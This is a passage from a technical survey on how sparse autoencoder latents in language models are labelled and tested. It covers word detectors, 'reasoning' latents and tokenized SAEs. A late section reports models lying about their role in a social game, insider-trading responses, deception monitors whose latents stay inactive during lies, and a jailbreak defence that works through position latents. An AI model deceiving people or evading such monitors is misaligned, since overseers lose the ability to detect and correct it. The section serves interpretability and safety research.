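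The wrong label scores nearly as well as the right one when the negative examples are random, but it does hardly better than guessing when they contain the concept without the word.

Fuzzing doesn't solve the problem. In the version Neuronpedia describes, the non-activating passages have random tokens marked. The judge therefore sees "nasty" marked in one passage and perhaps "Tuesday" or "of" in another, and the concept label is enough to tell them apart. EleutherAI's original version marked the wrong tokens in passages that do activate the latent, which is a harder test of location. But the judge was very poor at recognising the wrongly marked examples, even though those tokens were random.

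Testing on equal numbers of activating and non-activating passages also hides how rarely the latent fires. Paulo and colleagues state that activating contexts make up less than 0.01% of the relevant contexts for each latent. Suppose "nasty" occurs in one passage in 10,000. Out of a million passages, the judge would accept 97 of the 100 that contain it and about 100,000 of the rest. The label's precision, the share of accepted passages that activate the latent, would fall from 91% in the balanced test to about 0.1% in ordinary text. EleutherAI noted this weakness in 2024, calling random counterexamples a weak signal for precision.

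The example comes from a real latent that Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) examined in *SAEVerbalizer*, latent 64782 in an SAE for layer 16 of Gemma 3 27B. Its label on Neuronpedia is "describing bad or unpleasant things", but in the strongest examples the activation always peaks on "nasty", whether the text is about people, infections, substances or software.

Meng and colleagues trained a version of Gemma to name a latent from its decoder vector, without seeing any examples. They added the vector to the model's activations while it processed a fixed prompt, and the model completed the sentence "The target concept is:". For latent 64782, it produced "nasty". Two other latents in the same SAE show a similar contrast. Neuronpedia labels the one that peaks on "forever" as "lasting, enduring, eternal states" and the one that peaks on "sometimes" as "introduces contingencies", while the trained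 model produced "forever" and "sometimes".

The subjects vary, so latent 64782 probably doesn't need a particular topic, and the one-word label is the better guess. It remains a guess because the strongest examples can't show whether the latent also fires weakly on "foul" or stays inactive on some occurrences of "nasty". Labels from decoder vectors can be too specific as well. For a latent that peaks on "utmost", the trained model produced the label "utmost importance", although the examples also included utmost respect, care and precision.

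The paper's main accuracy measure probably can't detect the improvement from "describing bad or unpleasant things" to "nasty". A judge compares each new label with the one on Neuronpedia and counts them as agreeing if they overlap strongly or if one is a special case of the other. These two labels would most likely count as agreeing, even though one refers to a concept and the other to a specific word.

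Meng and colleagues also checked 200 random Neuronpedia labels by hand, for an SAE at layer 31 of the same model. For 155 of the latents, the strongest examples had no coherent pattern. The label was accurate for 23 of the other 45, or 11.5% of the whole sample. The failures include both wrong labels and latents that no short label would fit, and the result covers only one SAE.

### Scores for networks with random weights

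A language model with random weights hasn't learned any concepts, so an SAE trained on it can't find learned concepts. If explanation scores measured how well an SAE recovers them, the scores should be much lower for such a model. Heap and colleagues tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs, with 32 active latents per token, on five versions of the models:

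| Version | Token embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Randomised, embeddings kept | Trained | Random, with the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix |
| Randomised throughout | Random, with the trained mean and variance | Random, with the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix |
| Step 0 | As they were before training | As they were before training |
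| Control | New random numbers at every occurrence of a token | Trained |

In the control, "nasty" has a different vector each time it occurs, so the model gets no consistent information about which word is in the input. In the three random versions, a word still starts from the same vector every time it occurs.

Heap and colleagues took 100 random latents from each SAE and used Llama 3.1 70B to write and test their labels. They mainly report fuzzing scores, as an AUC. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the curves for the trained and random versions overlap, while the control is close to chance. The pattern held when they trained some of the SAEs on ten times as much text. In the 1-billion-parameter model, explanation scores stayed about the same even for SAEs with only four active latents per token, which reconstruct the activations much less accurately.

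Token-distribution entropy does separate the versions. It rises with depth in the trained model, so latents in later layers tend to spread their activation over more tokens. It is generally lower in the random models and doesn't rise in the same way, while in the control it is high at every depth.

Plotting entropy against explanation score for each latent shows a difference between the random and trained models that isn't visible in the averages. In the random versions of the largest model, latents with higher entropy tend to have lower scores, so the easiest latents to explain are the word detectors. This trend is weaker in the trained model, which also has latents with high entropy and high scores. These are the best candidates for contextual latents with good labels, although a latent that detects many related words regardless of context could also have both properties.

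The paper prints a few random latents with their labels, and some of the labels name concepts that the network can't have learned. In a step-0 model, one latent fires on "trainers" in passages about tennis coaches, medical simulators and Asics running shoes. Its label begins with "Nouns denoting people who train others". Nothing in the network connects the word with people before training, so the language model that wrote the label must have added the connection. In a fully randomised model, a latent fires on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", and its label is about individuals or entities with authority. Other labels are better. The label for a latent that fires on "papers" names the word, but it also describes written documents, even though one of the examples is about abrasive papers.

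There is a good reply to the claim that similar scores show a failure of the method. A random network can preserve real structure in its input, and an SAE may find that structure. Heap and colleagues make this argument themselves with a simple model. Suppose that the input is $x = Dz$, where only a few entries of $z$ are non-zero, and that a layer multiplies it by a random matrix $W$. The output is

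$$Wx = (WD)z$$

which is the same sparse $z$ with different directions. If the entries of $z$ stand for words, an SAE trained on the output can still find a latent for "papers", and the label "the word 'papers'" is as correct as it would be for a trained model. Toy experiments suggest that random networks can also make their inputs look sparser than they were. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in language models.

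This reply explains why correct word labels score well in a random network. It doesn't justify labels such as "people who train others", or make the average score better evidence of learned concepts. Heap and colleagues similarly conclude only that the average score doesn't establish that SAEs find more in trained models than in random ones, leaving open the possibility that they do.

Results for small models give less support to Heap and colleagues' finding. Bricken and colleagues found that explanation scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. Heap and colleagues say that random versions of their smaller models, including the 70-million-parameter one, had relatively low scores, and that the gap narrowed in larger models. Yet in the captions of their plots for the 70-million-parameter model, they describe the curves as similar. They also cite work on chess in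 which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones. With only 100 latents per SAE, they could also have missed a modest difference in average score.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) randomises parts of the SAE instead of the language model. One version has fixed random decoder vectors, another has random activation patterns, and a third keeps the decoder vectors near their random starting values. These versions scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. An SAE with random decoder vectors can still learn when each latent should fire, so it could produce word detectors that are easy to label.

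### Whether a latent fires on new text like its examples

Another way to test a label is to write new text that fits it. EleutherAI gave a language model 300 labels for GPT-2 latents and asked it to write ten activating sentences for each. For a significant fraction of the labels, the model's sentences did not activate the latent. The broad label for the "nasty" latent would probably fail too, since few sentences about unpleasant things contain the word "nasty". But when a latent doesn't activate, this test can't show whether the label is wrong or the latent is unreliable.

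In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested latents without using automatic explanations. For each latent, they gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 activating examples, each with ten tokens on either side of an activating token, and had it write ten similar texts. The latent's sensitivity is the share of these texts on which it fired. In preliminary experiments, adding an automatic explanation to the prompt made the latents less likely to fire on the generated texts. Tian and colleagues suspect this is because the explanations are sometimes too general.

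The first SAE studied had about a million latents for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Most latents had high sensitivity, but of the 1,347 with explanation scores of at least 0.9, 82 fired on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 of those fired on no more than a fifth. The correlation between sensitivity and explanation score was only 0.24. A latent with a good score may therefore still fail to fire on text that seems to fit it.

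To check whether the new texts were a poor match for the original examples, people compared some of them with those examples without knowing where each text came from. Of the 62 texts that had failed to activate a latent, they rated 79% as indistinguishable from its examples and only one as unrelated. They rated 83% of real activating texts as indistinguishable. This is good evidence that the latents failed to activate on relevant text, at least as far as a reader can judge relevance from a few short excerpts.

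Sensitivity falls as SAEs get wider. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 with about 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 with about a million. Tian and colleagues found the same trend in seven types of SAE for Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M. This is probably partly because wider SAEs split broad latents into narrower ones. If a latent activates on "the" only in abstract algebra texts, its examples may look like general mathematics, so many similar texts would fail to activate it.

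For these averages, Tian and colleagues kept a latent only if it fired on at least 90% of its own shortened examples. This excluded 51% of latents at the smallest width and 79% at the largest. Stricter and looser cut-offs gave the same trend. But the rule tends to exclude contextual latents that need more than ten tokens of preceding text, so word and phrase detectors are probably over-represented in what remains.

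High sensitivity is also no evidence against a one-word trigger. The language model is prompted to write new texts that preserve whatever the examples have in common. For the "nasty" latent, that would include the word itself, so the latent would fire on nearly every new text and have a sensitivity close to 1. Changing the prompt to require texts that keep the meaning but avoid the marked word would separate the two kinds of latent. A word detector's sensitivity would fall to about zero, while a contextual latent's should stay high.

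### Choosing text that could prove the label wrong

In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) replace random negatives with sentences that resemble the activating ones but do not activate the latent. For the "nasty" latent, any such sentence must lack the word, so the set would naturally include unpleasant things described in other ways. They report that this evaluation exposes biases in existing explanation methods. They also report that explanations improve when they are divided into components, to allow for latents with more than one meaning, and when a tree-based search revises them repeatedly.

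Some wrong labels can pass a test whose negatives are chosen only for similar meaning. Suppose a latent fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", but its label is "the word 'stop'". To show that this label is too broad, the negatives have to include "stop" in other phrases. A thorough test therefore needs both the "context only" and the "token only" inputs of the crossed test as negatives.

Other latents in the same SAE are another source of difficult negatives. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) analysed 722 human-written labels for latents in Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. About 82% of the latents shared their label with at least one other, and 101 were labelled "plural nouns". The annotators' notes show that some of these fire mainly in algebra or scientific writing, so the short label names the type of word and omits the context. The counts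 overstate the problem because they combine two models and many layers, and latents in different models or layers can legitimately share a label.

McCann proposes a score that tests whether a label distinguishes latent $f$ from $k$ latents with similar activations. For each similar latent $g$, the judge compares a text $t^+$ that activates only $f$ with a text $t^-$ that activates only $g$. If $J(t)$ is the probability that the judge gives for $f$ firing on text $t$, based on its label, the score is

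$$S = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{g} P\left(J(t^+) > J(t^-)\right)$$

The label "the word 'the'" would score about 0.5 on a latent for "the" in abstract algebra if the similar latents were for "the" in other subjects. McCann hasn't yet tried the score on real latents, and the choice of similar latents could cause problems. Detectors for "nasty" and "foul" never fire on the same token, so comparing activations token by token would make them look completely different. Comparing whole passages, or decoder vectors, would be more likely to show that they are similar.

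Looking for word detectors before writing any labels may take less compute. EleutherAI selected latents for which at most twenty distinct tokens covered the top 80% of activations, then placed each token among 19 random tokens and checked whether the latent still fired. A substantial share of latents in GPT-2's early layers passed this test of independence from context. The "nasty" latent would also pass if it responds to the word alone, and that result could then be included in the labelling model's prompt along with the examples.

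## Case study: "reasoning" latents that follow words

Reasoning models are language models that write out their working, often at length, before they answer. The working is full of words such as "wait", "but" and "alternatively". Several groups have reported SAE latents that represent reasoning, and other researchers have since tested whether such latents activate on the reasoning or only on these words.

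### How researchers find reasoning latents

The usual method is contrastive selection. Researchers run an SAE over reasoning traces and over ordinary text, and look for latents that are more active on the traces. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* starts this way. For each latent $i$ and text $x$, it takes the highest activation anywhere in the text, $a_i(x) = \max_t z_i(t)$. It then computes Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages divided by the pooled standard deviation $s_i$:

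$$d_i = \frac{\bar{a}_i^{\text{reasoning}} - \bar{a}_i^{\text{ordinary}}}{s_i}$$

The ordinary text came from the Pile, a large general collection. The traces came from one of two datasets, one covering hard mathematics problems and the other general questions. The researchers sampled 1,000 texts from each source, cut them to 64 tokens and kept the 100 latents with the highest d. In the main experiments, their average d is between 0.68 and 1.04, so these latents separate the two kinds of text.

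But reasoning traces also differ from web pages in many ways besides reasoning. They are often in the first person, use mathematical notation and introduce each step explicitly. The selection also depends heavily on the dataset. In two Gemma 3 models, the top 100 latents for mathematics and the top 100 for general questions have only 11 to 32 in common, depending on the layer, although a latent for reasoning in general should appear in both lists.

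Another method starts from the words. Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model that learned to reason from the traces of the larger DeepSeek-R1. They compared R1's traces with reference solutions to the same problems and chose ten words that are much more common in the traces. Each latent then got a ReasonScore. Let $m_i(A)$ be latent $i$'s average activation over a set of positions $A$, divided by the sum of these averages for all latents. If $R$ contains every position from two tokens before one of the ten words to three tokens after it, and $\bar{R}$ contains all other positions, the score is

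$$\text{ReasonScore}_i = m_i(R)\,H_i^{0.7} - m_i(\bar{R})$$

Here $H_i$ is the entropy of the latent's activation across the ten words, scaled to run from 0 to 1. If a latent fires near only one of the words, $H_i$ is 0 and the score can't be positive, so the formula screens out the purest single-word detectors. But it doesn't screen out latents that detect a list of words, because a latent that fires equally on all ten, wherever they occur, would get a very high score.

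Galichin and colleagues read the examples for the 200 highest-scoring latents and accepted 46 as latents for uncertainty, exploration or reflection. All the examples came from a dataset of reasoning traces, so they couldn't see from them how the latents respond to the same words in other kinds of text.

*Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* selects latents that raise the logits of keywords for a particular reasoning strategy. Li, Wang and colleagues, in *Feature Extraction and Steering for Enhanced Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, extract latents from ordinary step-by-step answers and steer with them.

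### The case for reasoning latents

The main evidence in favour comes from steering. Galichin and colleagues added a latent's decoder vector to the model's activations at twice the latent's highest recorded strength while the model wrote its answer. They measured accuracy on AIME 2024 (30 competition problems), MATH-500 (500 mathematics problems) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), taking the most common of four answers each time. These are some of their results:

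| Latent amplified | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | Average tokens on AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 93.2% | 50.0% | 12,400 |
| 61104 (uncertainty) | 66.7% | 95.0% | 53.0% | 12,000 |
| 4395 (reflection) | 56.7% | 95.4% | 52.0% | 14,700 |
| 16778 | 56.7% | 94.0% | 51.0% | 14,100 |
| 3942 | 56.7% | 93.0% | 46.5% | 11,100 |

Steering with six of the seven latents in the published table raised scores above the unsteered model's on all three benchmarks. Most made the traces longer, but latent 61104 produced the largest gain on AIME with slightly shorter traces, so length alone doesn't explain the improvement.

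The gains are modest in absolute terms, since 13.4 percentage points on AIME is four problems. Galichin and colleagues had picked most of these latents because they raised accuracy on MATH-500, which inflates the results on that benchmark.

The experiment also lacks a comparison with random latents. *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (Lin, Sondhi and Qi, 2026) reports one for the same model and SAE. Amplifying one latent with a high ReasonScore raised the model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 86.5% to 90.4%. Amplifying a random fifth of all latents at once, each much more gently, raised it to 90.1%. The two interventions are not equivalent, but the random latents helped almost as much even though they were not selected for any connection to reasoning.

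Steering with any of the sets of latents did not clearly improve Gemma 2 9B or Qwen3-8B over the unsteered model. Lin and colleagues observe that steering helped only where the unsteered model's output sometimes degenerates, a failure that many kinds of disturbance might prevent.

Steering a latent that only promotes the word "wait" could still improve a model's reasoning and accuracy. Once the model writes "wait", the word becomes part of its context and may lead it to check its work.

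Galichin and colleagues have better evidence from tracing where their latents came from. They trained an SAE on the base Llama model with general text, then continued training it on reasoning traces, on the reasoning model, or on both. They counted a latent as present if any of this SAE's decoder vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the latent's decoder vector. None of the 46 latents were present at the start. After continued training, 4% were present with reasoning traces alone, none with the reasoning model alone, and 51% or 60% with both, depending on the order.

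The base model had certainly seen "wait" and "perhaps", so the first SAE should have contained ordinary detectors for these words. The method found none of the 46 latents there, which counts against the simplest reading, that they are ordinary word detectors. This result fits token-in-context latents, which respond to such words only in reasoning traces, as well as it fits latents for uncertainty or reflection. The method also missed at least 40% of the latents at the final stage, when all of them should have been present, but that is not enough to explain why it found none in the first SAE.

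Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) found support for both sides in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*. They used a crosscoder, which is similar to an SAE but learns one set of latents for two models, here the same DeepSeek model and its base version. They estimated how much each of 32,768 latents changed the probability of "wait" at positions just before the word, and studied the 50 that raised it most and the 50 that lowered it most.

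Amplifying the latents that promote "wait" often produced nothing but "WaitWait...", and suppressing them made the word disappear. Amplifying latents that lower the word's probability made the model return to its first approach, express uncertainty or move to a final answer, but these examples all come from one prompt. On 100 mathematics problems, amplifying three of the latents that lower the probability of "wait" left accuracy between 79% and 84%, compared with 81% without steering. Amplifying one that promotes the word cut accuracy to 61%. Some latents do seem to change the course of the reasoning, but looking for latents that promote "wait" is a poor way to find them.

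### Inserting words into ordinary text

If a latent represents reasoning, a few words from reasoning traces shouldn't activate it in a text that contains no reasoning. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* tests this for each of the 100 candidates. For each latent, the researchers ranked single tokens, pairs and triples by its average activation on them in the traces. They inserted some of the highest-ranked ones into 500 ordinary texts and compared the latent's highest activation in each text with its highest activation in each of 500 unmodified ones.

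They tried eight ways of inserting tokens into text. Some put three tokens at the start, scattered them through the text, or replaced random words with them. Others inserted two pairs, one triple, or tokens together with the words that usually precede them. They classified each latent by its largest Cohen's d across the eight methods. The last column below converts d to a probability by assuming normal distributions, so it is only a rough guide for real activations.

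| Class | Cohen's d | Chance that a text with the insertion activates the latent more than one without |
|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | 0.8 or more | at least 71% |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | 64% to 71% |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | 56% to 64% |
| Context-dependent | below 0.2, or not significant | below 56% |

The paper covers 22 configurations, each a combination of model, layer, dataset and ranking method. These are the results for 20 of them, where "any" includes weak and partial responses:

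| Model and layer | Mathematics: token-driven | Mathematics: any | General questions: token-driven | General questions: any |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, 17 | 54% | 79% | 47% | 83% |
| Gemma 3 12B, 22 | 23% | 45% | 33% | 56% |
| Gemma 3 12B, 27 | 38% | 75% | 29% | 64% |
| Gemma 3 4B, 17 | 58% | 90% | 46% | 79% |
| Gemma 3 4B, 22 | 63% | 90% | 47% | 78% |
| Gemma 3 4B, 27 | 66% | 89% | 39% | 72% |
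| DeepSeek-R1 8B, 19 | 46% | 77% | 25% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 16 | 37% | 83% | 26% | 67% |
| Gemma 2 9B, 21 | 8% | 46% | 6% | 43% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 13 | 2% | 56% | 1% | 43% |

In the first seven rows, which are the main experiments, an average of 44% of candidates are token-driven, 12% partially so, 18% weakly so, and 26% context-dependent. The paper's headline range of 45% to 90% counts all three levels of response and covers only these seven rows, although the abstract gives it for all 22 configurations. In the Gemma 2 models, 43% to 56% of candidates respond, and hardly any respond strongly. The two remaining configurations use other measures to rank the latents of one Gemma 3 model, and 95% and 96% of those candidates respond.

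Token concentration is the share of a latent's activation that falls on its top 30 tokens. In all seven main model-layer combinations, fewer candidates have high concentration on mathematics than on general questions, yet in six of the seven, more of the mathematics candidates are token-driven. The two measures can disagree because a latent may respond to a hundred different words regardless of context. Such a latent would have low concentration, but inserting any three of the words would activate it.

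### What a response to insertion proves

Taking the best of eight insertion methods produces few positive results by chance. With 500 texts in each group, a d of 0.2 is more than three standard errors from zero, so a latent that doesn't respond to the insertions would reach it less than 1% of the time, even with eight attempts. Using the best result matters more for the interpretation, because a latent counts as token-driven if any one kind of insertion works.

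The paper gives a breakdown for only one configuration, in which putting the tokens at the start was the most effective method for 70% of latents. Later text can't affect the activation at those tokens, so this method tests the words without context, not within non-reasoning text. A latent could therefore be classed as token-driven even if it wouldn't activate on "wait" in a sentence about a bus stop.

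Cohen's d also doesn't measure how much of a latent's normal activation the words produce. Consider a token-in-context latent that reaches 8 on "wait" in a correction and 1 on "wait" alone. Suppose its highest activation is 8 in 1% of ordinary texts, with or without an insertion, and rises from 0 to 1 after the insertion in the other 99%. Then d is 1.3, and the latent counts as token-driven although the word alone produces only an eighth of the full response.

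The paper reports actual activations for layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B on mathematics. The median over the candidates is 26 in ordinary text, 69 after insertion and 144 in reasoning traces, which suggests that for a typical candidate the inserted words produce about a third of the increase. The averages are 417, 550 and 558, a much larger share, but a few latents with very large activations dominate them. Fewer latents respond to insertion in this configuration than in any other main experiment.

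The closest thing to a published reply supports the measurements. Lin and colleagues ran the procedure again on the DeepSeek model and found 46, 12, 21 and 21 latents in the four classes, compared with 46, 12, 19 and 23 in the original. They then measured how widely each latent draws on the preceding text. The influence of position $t$ on an activation at position $T$ is the squared length of the gradient with respect to the token embedding $x_t$. Dividing by the total gives a distribution over positions, and its entropy is the latent's nonlocality:

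$$p(t) = \frac{\lVert \partial z_i(T)/\partial x_t \rVert^2}{\sum_{t'} \lVert \partial z_i(T)/\partial x_{t'} \rVert^2}, \qquad H = -\sum_t p(t)\log_2 p(t)$$

As with token-distribution entropy, $2^H$ converts the result to an effective number, in this case of positions. A latent for the name "Robert" in Gemma 2 2B had a nonlocality of about 1 bit, or two positions. In the DeepSeek model, token-driven latents averaged 4.4 bits (about 21 positions) and context-dependent latents averaged 4.7 bits (about 26 positions).

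The difference has the expected sign but is small, and the token-driven latents are much less local than the "Robert" latent. A gradient shows which tokens could change an activation but not which are necessary for it, and the models differ. Still, many of the latents that respond to insertion are probably token-in-context latents rather than plain word detectors.

### The search for counterexamples

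Latents that did not respond to insertion were tested further. The researchers gave Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model, each latent's top tokens and strongest examples and asked it to guess what the latent detects. Gemini then wrote two kinds of text in batches of five. Text with the suspected pattern but no reasoning counted as a false positive if it activated the latent to more than half of its highest level on the traces. Paraphrases of the latent's strongest reasoning examples counted as false negatives if the activation fell below 5% of that level. The search ended after three false positives and three false negatives, or after ten rounds, and Gemini gave the final verdict.

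The researchers tested up to 20 latents in each configuration. None of the 248 latents in the main experiments or the 126 in the other configurations met their criteria for a genuine reasoning latent. To qualify, a latent had to activate on reasoning, stay inactive when the associated phrases appeared in other text, and still activate when the reasoning was paraphrased.

A search this long would catch most imperfect latents. Even if a latent responded correctly to 90% of Gemini's texts, ten rounds would yield three false positives and three false negatives about 79% of the time. But the latents failed much sooner. Of the 153 for which the paper gives the number of rounds, three-quarters needed no more than two. For those latents, Gemini wrote at most ten texts of each kind, and at least three of each kind produced errors.

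The published counterexamples are less convincing than the counts. For one latent in Gemma 3 4B, the texts meant to contain no reasoning include instructions to oneself about assembling a bookshelf, setting an alarm clock and checking a car's tyres ("I need to figure out which tire looks low"). Many people would call this simple reasoning.

Several of the paraphrases have the opposite problem, because they only state facts about the topic, while the original traces set out what to consider and in what order. One paraphrase is a statement that surrounding information helps AI systems interpret what a user wants. The latent doesn't fire on it, but that isn't a failure, because the sentence contains no reasoning. Other paraphrases are fairer tests. The paraphrase of a sum about stickers still includes the step of subtracting 4 from 7, but without "First" or "I need to", and the latent doesn't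 fire.

Gemini's explanations usually describe a style, such as planning aloud in the first person with words like "first", "then" and "need to". If the explanations are right, these latents respond to a shallow property of the context, like the latents for text format described earlier, rather than to individual words. The paper uses "confound" for both kinds of latent, so its results don't show that all the candidates follow words.

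The researchers don't describe a positive control, such as a latent for French text. Even a French latent might well fail the test if it also fired on French names in English text, as one of the neurons found by Gurnee and colleagues does. Without a latent that passes, it is hard to tell whether the candidates are unusually bad or the standard is too high for any single latent.

Lin and colleagues used a more forgiving test with a built-in comparison. They measured how much of a latent's activation survives a paraphrase, and how much survives when the tokens of the original are shuffled, which keeps the words and destroys the meaning. Let $z_{\text{orig}}$ be the original activation and $z_{\text{base}}$ the activation on an unrelated text:

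$$R(z) = \frac{z - z_{\text{base}}}{z_{\text{orig}} - z_{\text{base}}}, \qquad S = \mathrm{median}\,R(z_{\text{para}}) - \mathrm{median}\,R(z_{\text{shuffle}})$$

$S$ would be about −1 for an ideal word detector if the paraphrase removed the word, and about 1 for a latent that follows only meaning. The typical score rose steadily from the token-driven class to the context-dependent one. So the insertion test seems to measure something about words and meaning, even if its classes have misleading names.

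### Which conclusions survive

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* also reports a small steering experiment on layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B, with the three candidates that best separate mathematics traces from ordinary text:

| Latent amplified | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

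The fall from 37.9% to 13.6% is large, although the abstract calls these changes minimal. GPQA questions have four options, so the steered model did worse than guessing, most likely because steering at twice the maximum activation damaged its output. The experiment used only that strength, so it shows that the latents don't improve reasoning when steered this strongly, but it provides little evidence about what they represent.

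The best-supported finding is that a large contrastive difference doesn't justify the label "reasoning". In most configurations, inserting a few words raises the activation of more than half of the top candidate latents, and an independent team reproduced one of these results almost exactly. The stable-cue theorem discussed earlier gives a reason to expect this.

The results don't show that SAEs lack reasoning latents. The selection used texts of 64 tokens, so it could easily miss latents that respond to an argument developed over several hundred. The researchers also tested latents one at a time, which would miss reasoning spread over many. They used the same SAE as Galichin and colleagues but selected their own candidates and did not test the 46 latents that the earlier study had accepted, so the best-known examples of reasoning latents may or may not follow words.

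### What a wrong label costs

Suppose a developer monitors a model with a "backtracking" latent that actually detects the word "wait". Out of 1,000 passages, 100 contain a change of plan, and 60 of these use the word. Another 90 passages contain "wait" for other reasons, such as in a quotation. The monitor raises 150 alarms, of which 60 are correct, and misses 40 changes of plan. The latent could still score very well in a contrastive test between reasoning traces and web text, because "wait" is much more common in reasoning traces.

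These numbers are invented, but there is evidence for both kinds of error. *Oops, Wait* (2026) tracked the probability that a reasoning model assigns to its answer. It found that "wait" tends to introduce a new line of thought before that probability jumps, and often introduces a check of earlier work afterwards. Even a perfect detector for "wait" in reasoning would therefore fail to separate changing course from double-checking. For misses, Wang and colleagues found that two token-level SAEs caught fewer than 5% of backtracking passages once the cue words were gone.

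*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) put 38 language models in a social game where lying about their role was the easiest way to win, and all of them lied at least once. In Gemma 2, latents with automatic labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" mostly stayed inactive during the lies. In Llama 3.3 70B, turning more than a hundred deception-related latents up or down did not stop the model from lying, although turning down the banana latent did stop it from mentioning bananas.

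A natural explanation is that the deception latents activate on talk about deception. A model that falsely claims to be on the honest team doesn't use words like "betrayal", so such a latent wouldn't activate. This is an inference, because DeLeeuw and colleagues didn't test what activates the latents. They also describe their results as preliminary, with as few as two trials for some models.

They had more success with the activations of many unlabelled latents, which separated responses that carried out insider trading from refusals. However, the latents that differed most between the two had labels such as "Quantity fields in structured data" and "Financial trading transactions". Only responses that place a trade contain an order, so these latents may have detected the order rather than the decision to break the rules.

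*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compared deception classifiers trained on SAE latents with classifiers trained on the original activations of Gemma 2 27B. The latents gave no clear improvement overall, but they seemed to preserve most of the signal. An SAE can therefore retain information about deception even if no single labelled latent indicates it.

There is less evidence about refusals. The study of reasoning latents cites work in which certain latents predict and influence whether a model refuses, but also correlate with particular refusal phrases. A monitor built on these latents might miss a refusal that is worded unusually, though this is also an inference.

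Guo and colleagues showed that recorded activations generally don't determine what an intervention will do, so a latent can be useful for steering even if its label gives the wrong explanation of why it works.

Lin and colleagues found such a case when they examined a published defence against jailbreaks, prompts that wrap a harmful request in other text to get past a model's safety training. The defence uses 25 latents that respond differently to the harmful request when it stands alone and when it is wrapped. It would be natural to suppose that they recognise harm. But 21 of them fire almost exclusively on the first token of the unwrapped prompt, so they are position latents. Against a type of attack that played no part in selecting the latents, the defence had these results on 404 harmful requests:

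| Latents used for steering | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|
| None | 51.1% |
| All 25 | 88.7% |
| The 21 position latents | 91.1% |
| The 4 others | 50.4% |
| A random direction, as strong as the 21 | 63.0% |

The defence works, but the latents that respond to the request's content have no measurable effect on their own. Someone who believed that the latents recognise harm might also use them to flag harmful requests, but judging by where they fire, 21 of the 25 would miss any request that comes later in a conversation. Lin and colleagues did not test them as detectors.

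## Autoencoders designed to separate token from context

The tests described so far sort the latents of an SAE that has already been trained. Some researchers have instead changed the SAE itself to separate information about the token from information about the context. They have tried giving each token its own vector in the reconstruction, training some latents to stay steady between neighbouring tokens, subtracting what can be predicted from earlier text, and encoding the average activation over a whole passage.

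### A lookup vector for every token

Dooms and Wilhelm blame the frequency of short token sequences for the large number of token detectors, and their remedy is to make those detectors unnecessary. A tokenized SAE has an ordinary encoder, but its decoder also has a table with one vector for each vocabulary item:

$$\hat{x}_t = W_{\text{dec}}\,z(t) + b_{\text{pre}} + W_{\text{lookup}}(w_t)$$

The lookup vector doesn't count towards the limit on active latents. If every latent were off, the best entry for "told" would be the model's average activation at "told", minus $b_{\text{pre}}$. The table alone would explain all the variance between tokens. The latents only have to explain how the activation at one "told" differs from the average, so a latent that fires equally on every "told" is redundant.

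For layer 8 of GPT-2 small, tokenized SAEs matched the reconstruction quality of ordinary ones with about 25% fewer active latents. They also reached an ordinary TopK SAE's final quality six to ten times faster. In the larger Pythia-1.4B, replacing the layer 12 activations with an ordinary SAE's reconstruction raised the model's prediction loss by 7.6%, compared with 4.5% for a tokenized SAE. At layer 20, the increases were 15.5% for the ordinary SAE and 12.1% for the tokenized one. All the Pythia SAEs were trained only briefly.

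The comparison somewhat favours the tokenized SAE, because its table adds 50,257 vectors to the 12,288 latents of the GPT-2 SAEs. In a fairer test, a tokenized SAE with 6,144 latents still reconstructed activations better than an ordinary SAE with 49,152.

In each of the tokenized SAEs for layer 8, fewer than 5% of latents activated strongly on any token presented alone. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 76% reported earlier for the public RES-JB autoencoder, because it seems to count only activations above 5. But a comparison with an ordinary TopK SAE trained the same way also suggests that the tokenized SAE has fewer token-level latents. Its encoder weights were much less similar to the vectors for lone tokens, and more of its latents needed at least three tokens of text to come close to their maximum activation.

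Dooms and Wilhelm also scored 20 latents from each of five SAEs by hand, without knowing which SAE each latent came from. Complexity runs from 1 for a single token to 5 for deep meaning, and consistency from 1 for no visible pattern to 5 for no exceptions:

| SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 small | Complexity | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| RES-JB, no table | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| ReLU, no table | 1.1 | 3.6 |
| ReLU with table | 2.9 | 3.4 |
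| TopK, no table | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| TopK with table | 3.0 | 4.2 |

They call these results preliminary because the samples are small. The table raised complexity considerably in both matched pairs, but the best tokenized SAE is only half a point ahead of RES-JB, which has no table.

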